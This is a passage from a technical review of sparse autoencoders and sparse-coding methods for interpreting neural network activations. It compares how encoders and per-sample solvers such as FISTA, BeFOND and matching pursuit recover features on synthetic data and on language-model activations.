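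Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the key open problem. Their experiments do not establish this, because the training set stayed at 5,000 inputs as the number of features grew. With ten features active at a time, each feature occurs in about 500 inputs when there are 100 features, but in only about five when there are 10,000. A dictionary of 10,000 atoms could also memorize the training set by using one atom per input.

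The lasso objective would favor such memorization because it penalizes the sum of the weights. The ten weights in a typical true code add up to about 5, while a single unit-length atom pointing at the input needs a weight of only about 1.8. The paper varied the amount of data only at 100 features, so the failure at 10,000 could come from either a hard optimization problem or too little data.

Other evidence suggests that size alone does not make recovery impossible. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on data with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. In one of its two settings, a TopK SAE recovered the features almost perfectly. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained 67% to 73% of the variance in the data.

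### Replacing the encoder of a trained SAE

The most informative experiment kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery generally did not improve greatly, which suggests that the encoder was not the main problem. The SAE encoders and FISTA on the same dictionaries had MCCs of roughly 0.15 to 0.4, while DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code made no difference after 100 steps, as expected for a convex problem.

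Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. They found that the atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, so rescaling them did not help. They also checked whether FISTA's penalty was unsuitable. At 5,000 features, the best penalty raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, but FISTA with the true dictionary reached 0.95.

At that size, however, the test provides little evidence about SAEs in particular, because DL-FISTA also failed to learn the true atoms. The atoms learned by both methods had cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, and random directions in the same number of dimensions would score about 0.3. No solver can recover the features from dictionaries that are so close to random.

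TopK was an exception at 100 features. The cosine similarity of its atoms with the true ones was 0.93, and FISTA on its dictionary reached an MCC of 0.87 on withheld combinations. But only about half of the features that its own encoder activated were correct, and its codes scored below 0.45 in the tests with varying amounts of data. Here, the encoder seems to have been a larger problem than the dictionary. It is unclear whether the exception holds at larger sizes. According to the text, TopK's advantage vanishes there, but according to a figure caption, its cosine similarity stays above 0.9 throughout.

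Barin-Pacela and colleagues draw opposite conclusions in two abstracts of the paper. In the abstract for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, they blame dictionary learning and say that FISTA on an SAE's dictionary does not close the gap. In the proceedings of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence 2026, they blame the encoder and say that per-sample inference helps substantially, even with an SAE's dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues later cited the work for the ICML conclusion.

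The reported numbers fit the first conclusion better for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and the second better for TopK at 100 features. The two conclusions differ partly in emphasis, because a solver can improve on an encoder and still fall far short of the results possible with the true dictionary.

### Inference during training

Replacing the encoder after training shows the benefit of better inference with a fixed dictionary, but not what better inference would have done during training. An SAE learns its dictionary from the codes its encoder produces, so a poor encoder may cause a poor dictionary. DL-FISTA's results support this explanation, since it learned its dictionary from solver codes and that dictionary was much better in small problems.

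But DL-FISTA also finds its dictionary by least squares, while the SAEs use gradient descent, and their codes differed greatly in sparsity. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90 atoms for each input, although at most ten features were present. In 47 dimensions, 90 active atoms can reconstruct almost any input whatever their directions, so training did little to make the atoms match the true features.

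The SAEs were trained with a sparsity penalty of 0.0001, while FISTA used 0.1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the FISTA penalty to check that this mismatch did not explain the result, but they did so after training, when the SAE's dictionary was already fixed. TopK, which fixes the number of active features, learned a good dictionary at the same size. Better control of sparsity might therefore explain some of DL-FISTA's advantage over the other SAEs.

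A fairer test would train the same dictionary with the same optimizer and the same average number of active features, changing only how the codes are computed. A second comparison could fit a one-pass encoder to the finished DL-FISTA dictionary to measure how much of the benefit remains without a solver.

SAE dictionaries can nevertheless be a useful starting point. With 100 features, DL-FISTA started from a TopK dictionary went from an MCC of 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds, while a random start needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. Starting from ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries saved 20 to 50 rounds. All the starting points led to the same final quality, so training with solver codes could repair even the poor dictionaries. At 5,000 features and above, neither SAE nor random starts led to a good dictionary.

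### Known codes, known dictionary, or neither

O'Neill and colleagues separate inference from dictionary learning in another way, by giving the method part of the answer. Their main tests use 16 features in eight dimensions, with exactly three active at a time and normally distributed weights. They compare an ordinary SAE, an encoder with a hidden layer (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and methods that optimize each code separately.

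| Known to the method | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True codes | Train an encoder to predict the codes | The widest MLP had an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE |
| True dictionary | Find the codes | MLPs were nearly 10% better than the SAE, and per-sample optimization was best |
| Neither | Learn the dictionary and find the codes | Sparse coding gave codes over 10% better than the other methods; sparse coding and MLPs gave dictionaries about 10% better than the SAE |

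The first test measures only what the encoder can compute. Its result fits the theorem that a one-pass encoder cannot recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions. With 200 dimensions and 1,000 features, 20 of them active at a time, the MLP's advantage was slightly larger. MLPs of different widths needed about the same total training computation to overtake the SAE.

The other two tests together are in effect another encoder swap. Optimizing each code separately gave the best result with the true dictionary, but did about as well as the SAE's own encoder when the dictionary was learned by an SAE.

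Sparse coding also beat SAEs in nearly every other combination of feature count, dimension and sparsity. Its lead was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. The lead was smaller when some features were much more common and stronger than others, as in a Zipf distribution. The overall MCC fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6 when neither the codes nor the dictionary was known.

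The sparse coding method in these tests updated the codes and the dictionary together by gradient descent instead of using exact inference, and many weights that should have been zero stayed slightly above zero. In an additional test, O'Neill and colleagues used a standard program that alternates between solving the lasso with LARS and updating the dictionary. It recovered both the codes and the dictionary significantly better than their own sparse coding method, the SAEs and the MLPs.

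This is the most direct synthetic evidence in favor of exact codes during training, but the program also updates the dictionary differently, so the improvement may not come from the codes alone. The comparison also used basic SAEs, and O'Neill and colleagues left TopK and JumpReLU to future work. They describe the LARS method's problem as bilevel, but the method, like DL-FISTA, holds the codes fixed while updating the dictionary.

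### Where the two papers disagree

Both papers found that a solver does best with the true dictionary, that it usually helps little with an SAE's dictionary, and that per-sample inference during training produces better dictionaries on small problems. O'Neill and colleagues emphasize the encoder's limits as the cause, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues mostly blame the dictionary.

The MLP results suggest that the two explanations are connected. Changing only the encoder improved the learned dictionary by about 10%, so the encoder seems to cause at least part of an SAE's dictionary problem. This would be consistent with the failed swaps, because installing a better encoder after training can't improve the dictionary.

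The papers also give different impressions of more expressive encoders. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE in their three-feature example. The SAE recovered the codes almost perfectly on the combinations from training. It failed completely on the withheld combination, describing each of those inputs with a combination from the training data.

O'Neill and colleagues tested their MLPs on the same kinds of combinations as in training, so the findings are compatible. A more expressive encoder can fit familiar data better without learning a procedure that works on new combinations, a problem that a solver with the correct dictionary does not have.

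### Features in real networks

Both papers used synthetic data suited to sparse coding, in which every input was a sparse sum of fixed directions. The learned dictionary also had as many atoms as there were true features. In a real network, researchers do not know how many features exist or how many are active at once. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with ten million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, no method can guarantee recovery if more than about 185 are active. Researchers can keep synthetic data below such a limit, but real activations may exceed it.

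Real features may also be correlated or form hierarchies. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their main tests use uncorrelated features and constant sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) criticize common synthetic experiments as too small and unrealistic. Their benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, has correlated and hierarchical features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 features to test other measures of SAE quality.

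On this benchmark, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data better without learning the true features. They did so by exploiting interference between overlapping features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that more expressive encoders can easily overfit. Matching pursuit is greedy, so the result does not carry over directly to exact lasso codes. But exact inference can also lead to the wrong features, because the lasso objective itself can favor a dictionary that mixes a general concept with a specific one.

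Some features, such as the months of the year, may not be single directions, and other concepts may not combine by addition. Data generated by adding up fixed directions cannot show how often these cases occur in a language model, or what a lasso solver would return in them.

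## Language-model activations: detecting concepts and intervening on them

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers cannot directly measure whether a method has recovered them. Instead, they test whether a dictionary's features detect known concepts and whether editing those features selectively changes the model's behavior. Running a better solver on a trained SAE's dictionary improves reconstruction but has mixed effects on the features. Dictionaries trained with per-sample codes have scored higher than SAEs, by a small margin with lasso codes and a larger one with a variational method called BeFOND. None of these experiments used implicit differentiation.

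### Sparse probing and RAVEL

Sparse probing measures how well a few features detect a known concept, such as the profession described in a biography. The researcher computes codes for labelled texts, selects one or five features, and trains a logistic classifier on those features alone. A high score with one feature means a single coordinate of the code tracks the concept. A weaker test trains the classifier on the whole code and usually compares it with a baseline classifier trained on the raw activations. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues applied sparse probing to SAEs and found that SAE codes had no consistent advantage over this baseline.

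RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. A city's attributes, for example, include its country and its language. The researcher picks the features that seem to represent one attribute, replaces their values with those from another city, and asks the model about each attribute. An edit might aim to make the model answer that Paris is in Japan while it still answers that people there speak French.

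The cause score measures how often the target attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The disentanglement score is the mean of the two. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every other attribute and never change the target.

Changing a feature's value by $\delta$ adds $\delta d_j$ to the activation, so results on RAVEL depend on both the codes and the atoms. Errors in the code can make an edit inaccurate. In the two-atom example, a tied one-pass encoder gives the input $x = d_1$ the code $(0.9, 0.5)$. Setting the second feature to zero then subtracts $0.5d_2$ from the activation, and a neuron with input weights $d_1$ receives 0.7 instead of 1. In the exact code, $(0.9, 0)$, the second feature is already zero, so the same edit changes nothing.

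### Better inference on a trained SAE's dictionary

In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried replacing SAE encoders with gradient pursuit, a sparse coding algorithm. Lewis Smith, in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, called this inference-time optimization and used it mainly to judge dictionaries separately from their encoders. Each step of gradient pursuit adds the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, moves all the chosen weights along the gradient, and sets any negative weight to zero. The method needs only matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs, but it is greedy, so its codes are not exact.

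On a one-layer language model, the new codes preserved the model's predictions much better than the SAE encoders' codes did with the same number of active features. The same solver did very badly with random atoms, so the trained dictionaries contained useful directions. Smith saw similar results on larger models.

The best dictionary came from an SAE with 99 active features per input, even when the solver was limited to far fewer. The same pattern appeared when Smith used the SAE's own encoder and kept only its largest outputs. With 20 active features, atoms trained with about 100 active did better than atoms trained with 20. The best sparsity for learning a dictionary may therefore differ from the best sparsity for using it. With the lasso, a researcher could apply this by training with a smaller $\lambda_1$ than the one used for the final codes.

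It was less clear that the features themselves had improved. For one feature that Smith plotted, the solver and the encoder agreed closely on strong activations, but their weak activations were barely correlated. A one-pass encoder should make the most mistakes on weakly active features, so some disagreement is expected, but it does not show which code is right. Smith inspected a few features by hand, found no obvious difference in interpretability, and did not recommend replacing SAE encoders without a more detailed study.

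Some interventions need only the atoms. In the same update, Conmy and Nanda steered GPT-2 XL towards angry text by adding a single SAE atom for anger to its activations. They had found the atom in a steering vector, the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm", and it worked better than the full vector. For weddings, however, a vector built from hand-picked interpretable features did notably worse than the original steering vector. Changing only the solver would not alter the atoms in either case, but it might lead a researcher to choose different ones.

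Later work measured how much of an SAE's reconstruction error better inference can remove, and found that the amount depends on the dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies dictionaries whose atoms have only a few non-zero entries, which saves storage. Its solver is orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that refits all the chosen weights whenever it adds an atom. For the input $d_1 + 0.5d_2$ in the two-atom example, this method returns the true weights, 1 and 0.5, whereas plain matching pursuit gives 1.3 and 0.32.

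For dictionaries with seven non-zero entries per atom, replacing the encoder with a solver raised the recovered share of the model's loss by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. This closed most of the gap to SAEs with denser atoms. The encoder's shortfall was largest for the most compressed dictionaries, so these gains probably overstate what a solver would add to an ordinary SAE.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines the part of an SAE's error that no linear function of the activation can predict. Inference-time optimization increased the variance explained but reduced this nonlinear error only slightly. Most of the nonlinear error therefore seems to come from something other than the encoder, such as missing atoms or structure that a sparse sum of fixed directions cannot represent.

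Sun, Wang and Hu, in *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), attribute several common defects to amortized inference, such as feature absorption, dead features, and feature splitting, in which one concept is divided among several features. They compared the ordinary encoder with a semi-amortized method, which refines the encoder's code with further ISTA steps, and a non-amortized method, which solves for the code without the encoder. They report that relying less on the encoder significantly reduced various defects.

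The detailed results summarized by Vafaii and colleagues are more mixed. Refining the codes of a BatchTopK SAE improved reconstruction but hardly changed its probing scores. Solving for the codes without the encoder made splitting worse for a TopK SAE on Gemma and increased the number of dead features for a standard SAE on Pythia. On Pythia-160M, however, both methods made targeted probes more selective and generally raised intervention scores.

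A more accurate solver can make feature splitting worse because it may use only one of several near-duplicate atoms. Suppose an SAE has learned two unit-length atoms for the same concept, with an inner product of 0.99. A tied one-pass encoder activates both whenever the concept is clearly present. For a unit-length input in the plane of the two atoms, the exact lasso code at $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ uses both only within about 3.6 degrees of the midpoint between them, and otherwise uses only the nearer one. If the concept's activations vary more widely than that, each atom detects only some of them, and a single-feature probe misses the rest. These misses result from the redundant atom in the dictionary, not from errors in the codes.

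Sun and colleagues also propose a compromise, LocA-SAE, which sorts features into groups and gives each group its own one-pass encoder. It eliminated dead features on Gemma but scored below a standard SAE on the same probes. A dictionary can therefore use all its atoms and still not predict concepts better.

### Dictionaries trained with lasso codes

These experiments left the SAE's dictionary unchanged, and in synthetic tests the dictionary was usually the larger problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained dictionaries on language-model activations with DL-FISTA, which alternates between computing codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary by least squares. They used a classifier on each method's codes for eight text-classification data sets from SAEBench, a public collection of tests for SAEs. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent over three seeds, with standard errors for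 Gemma and standard deviations for Pythia.

| Model | Atoms | DL-FISTA | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 95.79 ± 0.06 | 94.63 ± 0.05 | 95.62 ± 0.04 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 2,048 | 92.38 ± 0.07 | 92.21 ± 0.02 | 92.21 ± 0.16 |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA made about 22% fewer errors than the TopK SAE. It was ahead on all eight data sets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points. Variation between seeds is far too small to explain the average difference.

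The advantage over raw activations is much weaker. The difference of 0.17 points amounts to about 4% fewer errors. It is roughly 2.4 standard errors, but these reflect only variation between seeds, not variation between data sets. DL-FISTA beat raw activations on six of the eight data sets. If the two methods were equally good and the data sets independent, a result at least that favorable would occur about 14% of the time. The data sets are not fully independent, since three use the same collection of biographies and two use Amazon reviews. On Pythia, DL-FISTA again leads by 0.17 points, about the same as the variation between seeds in the raw-activation score.

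The experiment shows that lasso codes can keep slightly more usable information about these labels than a TopK SAE's codes. It does not show that individual atoms match concepts, because a classifier on the whole code can combine many atoms. DL-FISTA and the SAE also learn their dictionaries differently, so better codes may not fully explain the gap.

The tests also leave out new combinations of familiar concepts, where a solver should in theory have the greatest advantage. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

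*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses greedy codes and works on much larger models, with up to 405 billion parameters. It builds a dictionary from the activations, adding those that the existing atoms reconstruct badly. With a million tokens, it matched the performance of SAEs trained on hundreds of millions. On Pythia, replacing activations with ITDA reconstructions harmed predictions about as much as SAE reconstructions did, or slightly more, but on Gemma-2 it harmed them substantially more. Per-sample inference therefore does not guarantee a better dictionary than SAE training, at least when the codes are greedy and the atoms are copies of activations.

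### How BeFOND infers and learns

BeFOND, the method that Vafaii and colleagues introduced in October 2026, produced the strongest language-model results for per-sample inference. It treats each atom as either present or absent. The code for an input is a list of probabilities $r_i$, one per atom, with no separate measure of strength. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension and atom $i$ has prior probability $\pi_i$, inference minimizes the free energy

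$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Dr\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i r_i(1 - r_i)\|d_i\|^2 + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(r_i \,\|\, \pi_i),$$

up to a constant. The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalizes uncertainty about whether an atom is present, and the third penalizes departures from the prior.

Let $u_i$ be the log-odds of atom $i$, so that $r_i = 1/(1 + e^{-u_i})$. Inference follows

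$$\dot u_i = \log\frac{\pi_i}{1 - \pi_i} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big[d_i^\top\Big(x - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j d_j\Big) - \tfrac12\|d_i\|^2\Big] - u_i .$$

The sum subtracts what the other atoms already explain, so overlapping atoms compete as they do in the lasso. At convergence, each atom's log-odds equal its prior log-odds plus the evidence from the remaining part of $x$.

This rule is a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities. The ordinary gradient with respect to $u_i$ contains a factor $r_i(1 - r_i)$, so an atom's probability would hardly change when it is near zero or one. The natural gradient cancels that factor.

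In the two-atom example with $x = d_1$, suppose the noise variance is 0.1 and each atom has a prior probability of 0.1. Without the competition term, the atoms get probabilities of 0.94 and 0.23. With it, the second probability falls to 0.001. The exact posterior probabilities are 0.93 and 0.018, so BeFOND removes the false activation but underestimates the second atom's probability. This error arises because BeFOND treats the atoms as independent, although in the exact posterior they are dependent because they compete to explain $x$.

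The dictionary follows a natural gradient of the same free energy:

$$\dot D = \eta\,\big(\langle x r^\top\rangle - DE\big)E_p^{-1}, \qquad E = \big\langle rr^\top + \operatorname{diag}(r_i(1 - r_i))\big\rangle .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and the angle brackets denote averages over a batch of inputs. The matrix $E_p$ has the same form as $E$ but uses the prior probabilities instead of the inferred ones.

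BeFOND treats the codes as fixed when it updates the dictionary. As with alternating minimization on the lasso objective, this still gives the correct gradient once the codes have converged, so BeFOND does not need to differentiate through its inference.

The factor $E_p^{-1}$ helps the dictionary learn rare features. Under an ordinary gradient, an isolated feature that occurs in one input in 10,000 is learned 1,000 times more slowly than one that occurs in one input in ten. If the frequencies of 16,384 features are inversely proportional to their ranks, the slowest direction takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. Adam, the usual optimizer for SAEs, reduces this minimum ratio to 128 in an idealized analysis with known codes. Under the natural gradient, all directions are learned at the same rate if $E_p = E$. This requires the prior to match the inferred codes on average,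 including their correlations, so it can hold only approximately for real features.

Vafaii and colleagues first tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. In a test with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, BeFOND recovered the atoms and detected the rarest quarter of the features better than every baseline. Its lead over one-pass SAEs grew as the atoms overlapped more. Removing the competition between atoms reduced recovery when overlap was high. Versions that used ordinary gradients, which were tuned separately, learned more slowly and recovered the features less well.

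### BeFOND on Gemma

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND and the baselines on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 50 million tokens for each method. They also included the released Gemma Scope SAEs in the comparison, which were trained on up to 8 billion tokens. Sparse probing covered 113 classification tasks. The table gives the results for dictionaries of 524,288 features, with standard deviations over training seeds.

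| Method | Training tokens | Single-feature accuracy | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 ± 0.002 | 0.827 ± 0.001 |
| One-pass SAE | 50 million | 0.774 ± 0.002 (Matryoshka BatchTopK) | 0.748 ± 0.004 (BatchTopK) |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 8 billion | 0.7735 | 0.7555 |
| Iterative mean-field with Adam | 50 million | 0.751 ± 0.007 | 0.685 ± 0.029 |

The RAVEL result is more impressive. BeFOND beat BatchTopK on both parts of the score: it changed the target attribute more often (cause, 0.800 against 0.719) and disturbed the others less (isolation, 0.854 against 0.776). Even with 16,384 features, BeFOND scored 0.786, higher than BatchTopK with 32 times as many.

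BeFOND's probing advantage is smaller, at 1.5 percentage points for the largest dictionary, or about 7% fewer errors. At 16,384 features, its single-feature accuracy was 0.771, about 0.3 percentage points above Matryoshka's. The methods were closer when the classifier could use five features, and their rankings on measures other than accuracy changed with dictionary size. BeFOND seems to concentrate concepts in single features somewhat better, which matters less when a classifier can combine several.

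Both differences at the largest size are much greater than the variation between seeds. But all the seeds used the same layer of one model, so the results may not hold for other layers or models.

Most of the claimed reduction in training data does not require BeFOND. BeFOND reached Gemma Scope's single-feature probing score after about 6 million tokens, over 1,000 times fewer than Gemma Scope used. The Matryoshka SAE, which uses no iterative inference, also matched that score with 50 million tokens, 160 times fewer than Gemma Scope.

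Preprocessing may account for some of the difference in results between BeFOND and Gemma Scope. BeFOND and the baselines trained with it used whitened activations, which are rescaled to remove correlations and give every direction the same variance. Gemma Scope used its original preprocessing. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) shows that scaling alone can change which features a TopK SAE learns. Its synthetic inputs varied in scale by a factor of up to 100 between directions. Undoing the scaling raised the match with the true atoms from 0.50 to 0.84 when the features came from the unscaled space, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they came from the scaled space.

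Whitening is a different kind of rescaling, and real features may not behave like these synthetic ones. Still, the comparison with Gemma Scope does not separate the effect of preprocessing from that of the method. The comparisons with BatchTopK and Matryoshka are cleaner because those SAEs were trained on the same whitened activations.

### Why iteration is not enough

Iterative inference alone cannot explain BeFOND's gains. Like BeFOND, the iterative mean-field baseline optimizes a variational code separately for each input. At evaluation it ran 20 inference steps, twice as many as BeFOND, yet its RAVEL score was 0.063 below that of the one-pass BatchTopK SAE. It also trailed Matryoshka by 2.3 percentage points in single-feature probing.

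The baseline learned its dictionary with Adam, which suggests that BeFOND's learning rule accounts for much of the improvement. But the two methods also use different inference procedures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rule. A cleaner test on Gemma would keep BeFOND's inference and replace only its dictionary update with Adam.

When $E_p = E$, BeFOND's learning rule moves the dictionary directly towards $\langle xr^\top\rangle E^{-1}$, the minimizer of the free energy for the current codes. DL-FISTA's much older least-squares update has nearly the same form, $\langle xz^\top\rangle\langle zz^\top\rangle^{-1}$ when the length limit is ignored. Both updates divide out how often each feature occurs, so atoms do not learn more slowly merely because they are rare. These are also the two methods that did better than SAEs on Gemma, while the mean-field baseline relies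 on Adam. The frequency correction might explain their better results, but this is only a hypothesis, because few methods were compared and they differ in many other ways. It would be easy to test by training DL-FISTA's dictionary with Adam instead of least squares.

In bilevel training too, the rarer a feature is, the less it contributes to the gradient, even when the implicit gradient is exact. Researchers who compute exact codes and gradients may therefore still need a better optimizer to learn rare features from a limited number of tokens.

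### How close these tests come to bilevel training

None of these studies trained a dictionary on language-model activations by implicit differentiation through a lasso. Their results are indirect evidence of what that experiment would show, and some of the studies are much closer to it than others.

| Method | Codes | Dictionary training | Main difference from bilevel lasso training |
|---|---|---|---|
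| DL-FISTA | Lasso | Least squares, with codes fixed | Omits the derivative of the code |
| BeFOND | Variational | Natural gradient, with codes fixed | Has a different, non-convex inner problem |
| ITDA | Greedy | Selection of activations | Uses neither exact codes nor gradients |
| Inference-time optimization | Greedy | Ordinary SAE training | Uses a solver only after training |
| Non-amortized inference (Sun and colleagues) | ISTA | Ordinary SAE training | Uses a solver only after training |

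*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) comes close mathematically, since it recasts SAEs as solutions to a bilevel problem. It aims to show that each SAE architecture builds in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, so switching architectures can reveal some concepts and hide others. But a bilevel problem does not necessarily require an iterative solver. For example, a ReLU encoder returns the non-negative vector closest to $W_e x + b_e$. Finding this vector is an inner optimization problem, but each coordinate has its own closed-form solution, so one atom's coefficient does not affect another's.

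DL-FISTA is the closest proxy for bilevel training. By Danskin's theorem, it follows the true gradient of the lasso objective without the implicit derivative when its codes have converged. Its probing results on Gemma are therefore good evidence about what bilevel training would achieve with that objective, apart from differences in the optimizer. They provide no evidence about objectives that need the implicit derivative, such as preserving the language model's output.

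BeFOND has the better results but is a more distant proxy for exact lasso coding. Its code records whether an atom is present but not how strongly, and its inner problem can have several local minima. The RAVEL gain shows that a per-sample method can intervene more selectively than the SAEs tested, but not that exact lasso codes would do the same. DL-FISTA's published language-model tests do not include RAVEL.

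A direct test could start with two copies of a DL-FISTA dictionary and train both for a short final stage with the change in the language model's output added to the loss. One copy would use the implicit gradient, and the other would hold the codes fixed. Comparing them on single-feature probing and RAVEL would measure what the implicit derivative adds, since the dictionaries and their codes would otherwise be the same.

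## Hierarchy, absorption and reproducibility of the learned features

Per-sample inference can change which features a dictionary contains as well as how accurately it describes each input. Greedy codes separated general concepts from specific ones in a small synthetic test, but on a language model they seem to make feature absorption worse. Dictionaries trained with lasso-based codes are more consistent across training runs than SAE dictionaries, but the margin over the best SAE is sometimes small, and on one language model this consistency depended on correcting the lasso's shrinkage.

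### Matching pursuit, one atom at a time

Matching pursuit starts with every weight at zero and the residual equal to the input. It then repeats three operations:

1. Compute the inner product of every unit-length atom with the residual, and pick the atom with the largest one.
2. Add that inner product to the atom's weight.
3. Subtract the atom's contribution from the residual.

It stops after a fixed number of steps or when the residual is small enough.

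In the earlier example, $x = d_1 + 0.5d_2 = (1.3, 0.4)$. The atoms' inner products with $x$ are 1.3 and 1.1, so the first step gives $d_1$ a weight of 1.3 and leaves the residual $(0, 0.4)$. The second step gives $d_2$ a weight of 0.32. The weight on $d_1$ should be 1, and correcting it would require a negative step. The method never takes a negative step here because it always selects the atom with the largest inner product.

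The method is greedy. Each step makes the best single addition, but the resulting code may not be the best overall. A lasso solver adjusts all the weights together, so its final code does not depend on which atom became active first.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) turns matching pursuit into an SAE encoder, MP-SAE. The encoder uses the dictionary's atoms as its weights, so the dictionary is the only large matrix to train.

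### The case for greedy codes

A one-pass encoder can recover codes reliably only if the atoms are nearly perpendicular. Costa and colleagues argue that hierarchical concepts break this assumption. In their model, atoms at different levels are perpendicular, but atoms at the same level may overlap. For example, "dog" and "cat" could have similar directions, both perpendicular to "animal".

Matching pursuit suits this structure. After it subtracts the projection of the residual $r$ onto a unit-length atom $d$, the new residual is exactly perpendicular to $d$, because $d^\top\big(r - (d^\top r)d\big) = 0$. The next step therefore picks an atom to fit what the last one left unexplained. This perpendicularity is guaranteed only for the most recent atom, but Costa and colleagues found that residuals were often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier atoms too.

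The test used 20 synthetic concepts arranged in a tree, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. When siblings overlapped slightly, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption, with child atoms tilted towards their parents. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones must also reconstruct the input, kept the levels apart but made sibling atoms point away from each other. Only MP-SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations, though its recovery also worsened when siblings overlapped strongly.

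A companion paper by the same team, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), used images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 atoms and ten active at a time. It measured overlap with the Babel function,

$$\mu_1(r) = \max_{|S| = r}\ \max_{j \notin S}\ \sum_{i \in S} |d_i^\top d_j| ,$$

which is the largest total overlap between one atom and $r$ others. For the atoms $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, $\mu_1(2)$ is 1.2, because the first atom has an overlap of 0.6 with each of the others.

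The atoms in MP-SAE's dictionary overlapped more than those in the one-pass SAEs' dictionaries, but the atoms it used together on an image overlapped less. The atoms it picked first tended to resemble whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes. An SAE that can handle overlapping atoms may therefore learn a different kind of dictionary, with both broad and detailed atoms.

On CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space, one-pass SAEs learned features that mostly responded to either images or captions, whereas many MP-SAE features responded to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that MP-SAE's early steps remove what is specific to images or text, leaving shared content for later steps to encode. They offer MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchical structure, not as a generally better SAE.

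### More absorption on a language model

An informal test on Gemma-2-2B in December 2025 gave a much less favorable result. It compared MP-SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, all with about 32,000 features and trained on layer 12 activations from 300 million tokens. The MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations better at both sparsity levels (about 85 and 265 active features). But they did notably worse at sparse probing, with either one or 16 features, and much worse on SAEBench's measure of absorption. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption. The MP-SAEs had no dead features, even though their training included nothing to prevent them.

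A likely explanation is that absorption improves reconstruction for a given number of active features, so a more expressive encoder can exploit it more fully. In the husky example, a husky's activation is $v_1 + v_2$ and another dog's is $v_1$. After one matching-pursuit step, the true dictionary reconstructs a husky with a squared error of 1, while a dictionary with the mixed atom $(v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs it exactly. After two steps, both are exact. Absorption therefore helps when few features can be active, which may help explain why the small synthetic tree and the language model gave opposite results.

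The test covered only a few SAEs on one layer of one model. The absorption measure might also be misleading for this type of encoder, although there is no known reason to expect that. Intervention benchmarks were too slow to run on the MP-SAEs.

Part of the result has since held up in other tests. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested single features on 113 text-classification tasks. MP-SAEs had an average AUC of 0.67 on both Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small, while BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.73 and 0.75. But MP-SAEs were among the best methods on the image models CLIP and DINOv2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also found on synthetic data that MP-SAEs reconstructed better without learning the true features.

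The objection partly applies to exact lasso codes too. The lasso objective also favors the mixed dictionary, and the solver then automatically gives the "dog" atom a coefficient of zero for huskies. A one-pass encoder can produce the same absorption by using the weights $v_1 - v_2$ for "dog", but it has to learn them.

Better inference therefore gives no reason to expect less absorption when the dictionary is trained on the same objective. Sun and colleagues reported fewer defects when they relied less on the encoder, but they used dictionaries that SAEs had already learned. Settling the question would require absorption scores for dictionaries trained with lasso codes. Choi and colleagues trained such dictionaries but do not report these scores.

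### Fragmented concepts in images

Vision models divide an image into patches and produce an activation vector for each one. An SAE then encodes each patch separately. According to Mencattini and colleagues, this fragments visual concepts. For example, a "grass" feature may cover only parts of a lawn, while other features account for the patches in between.

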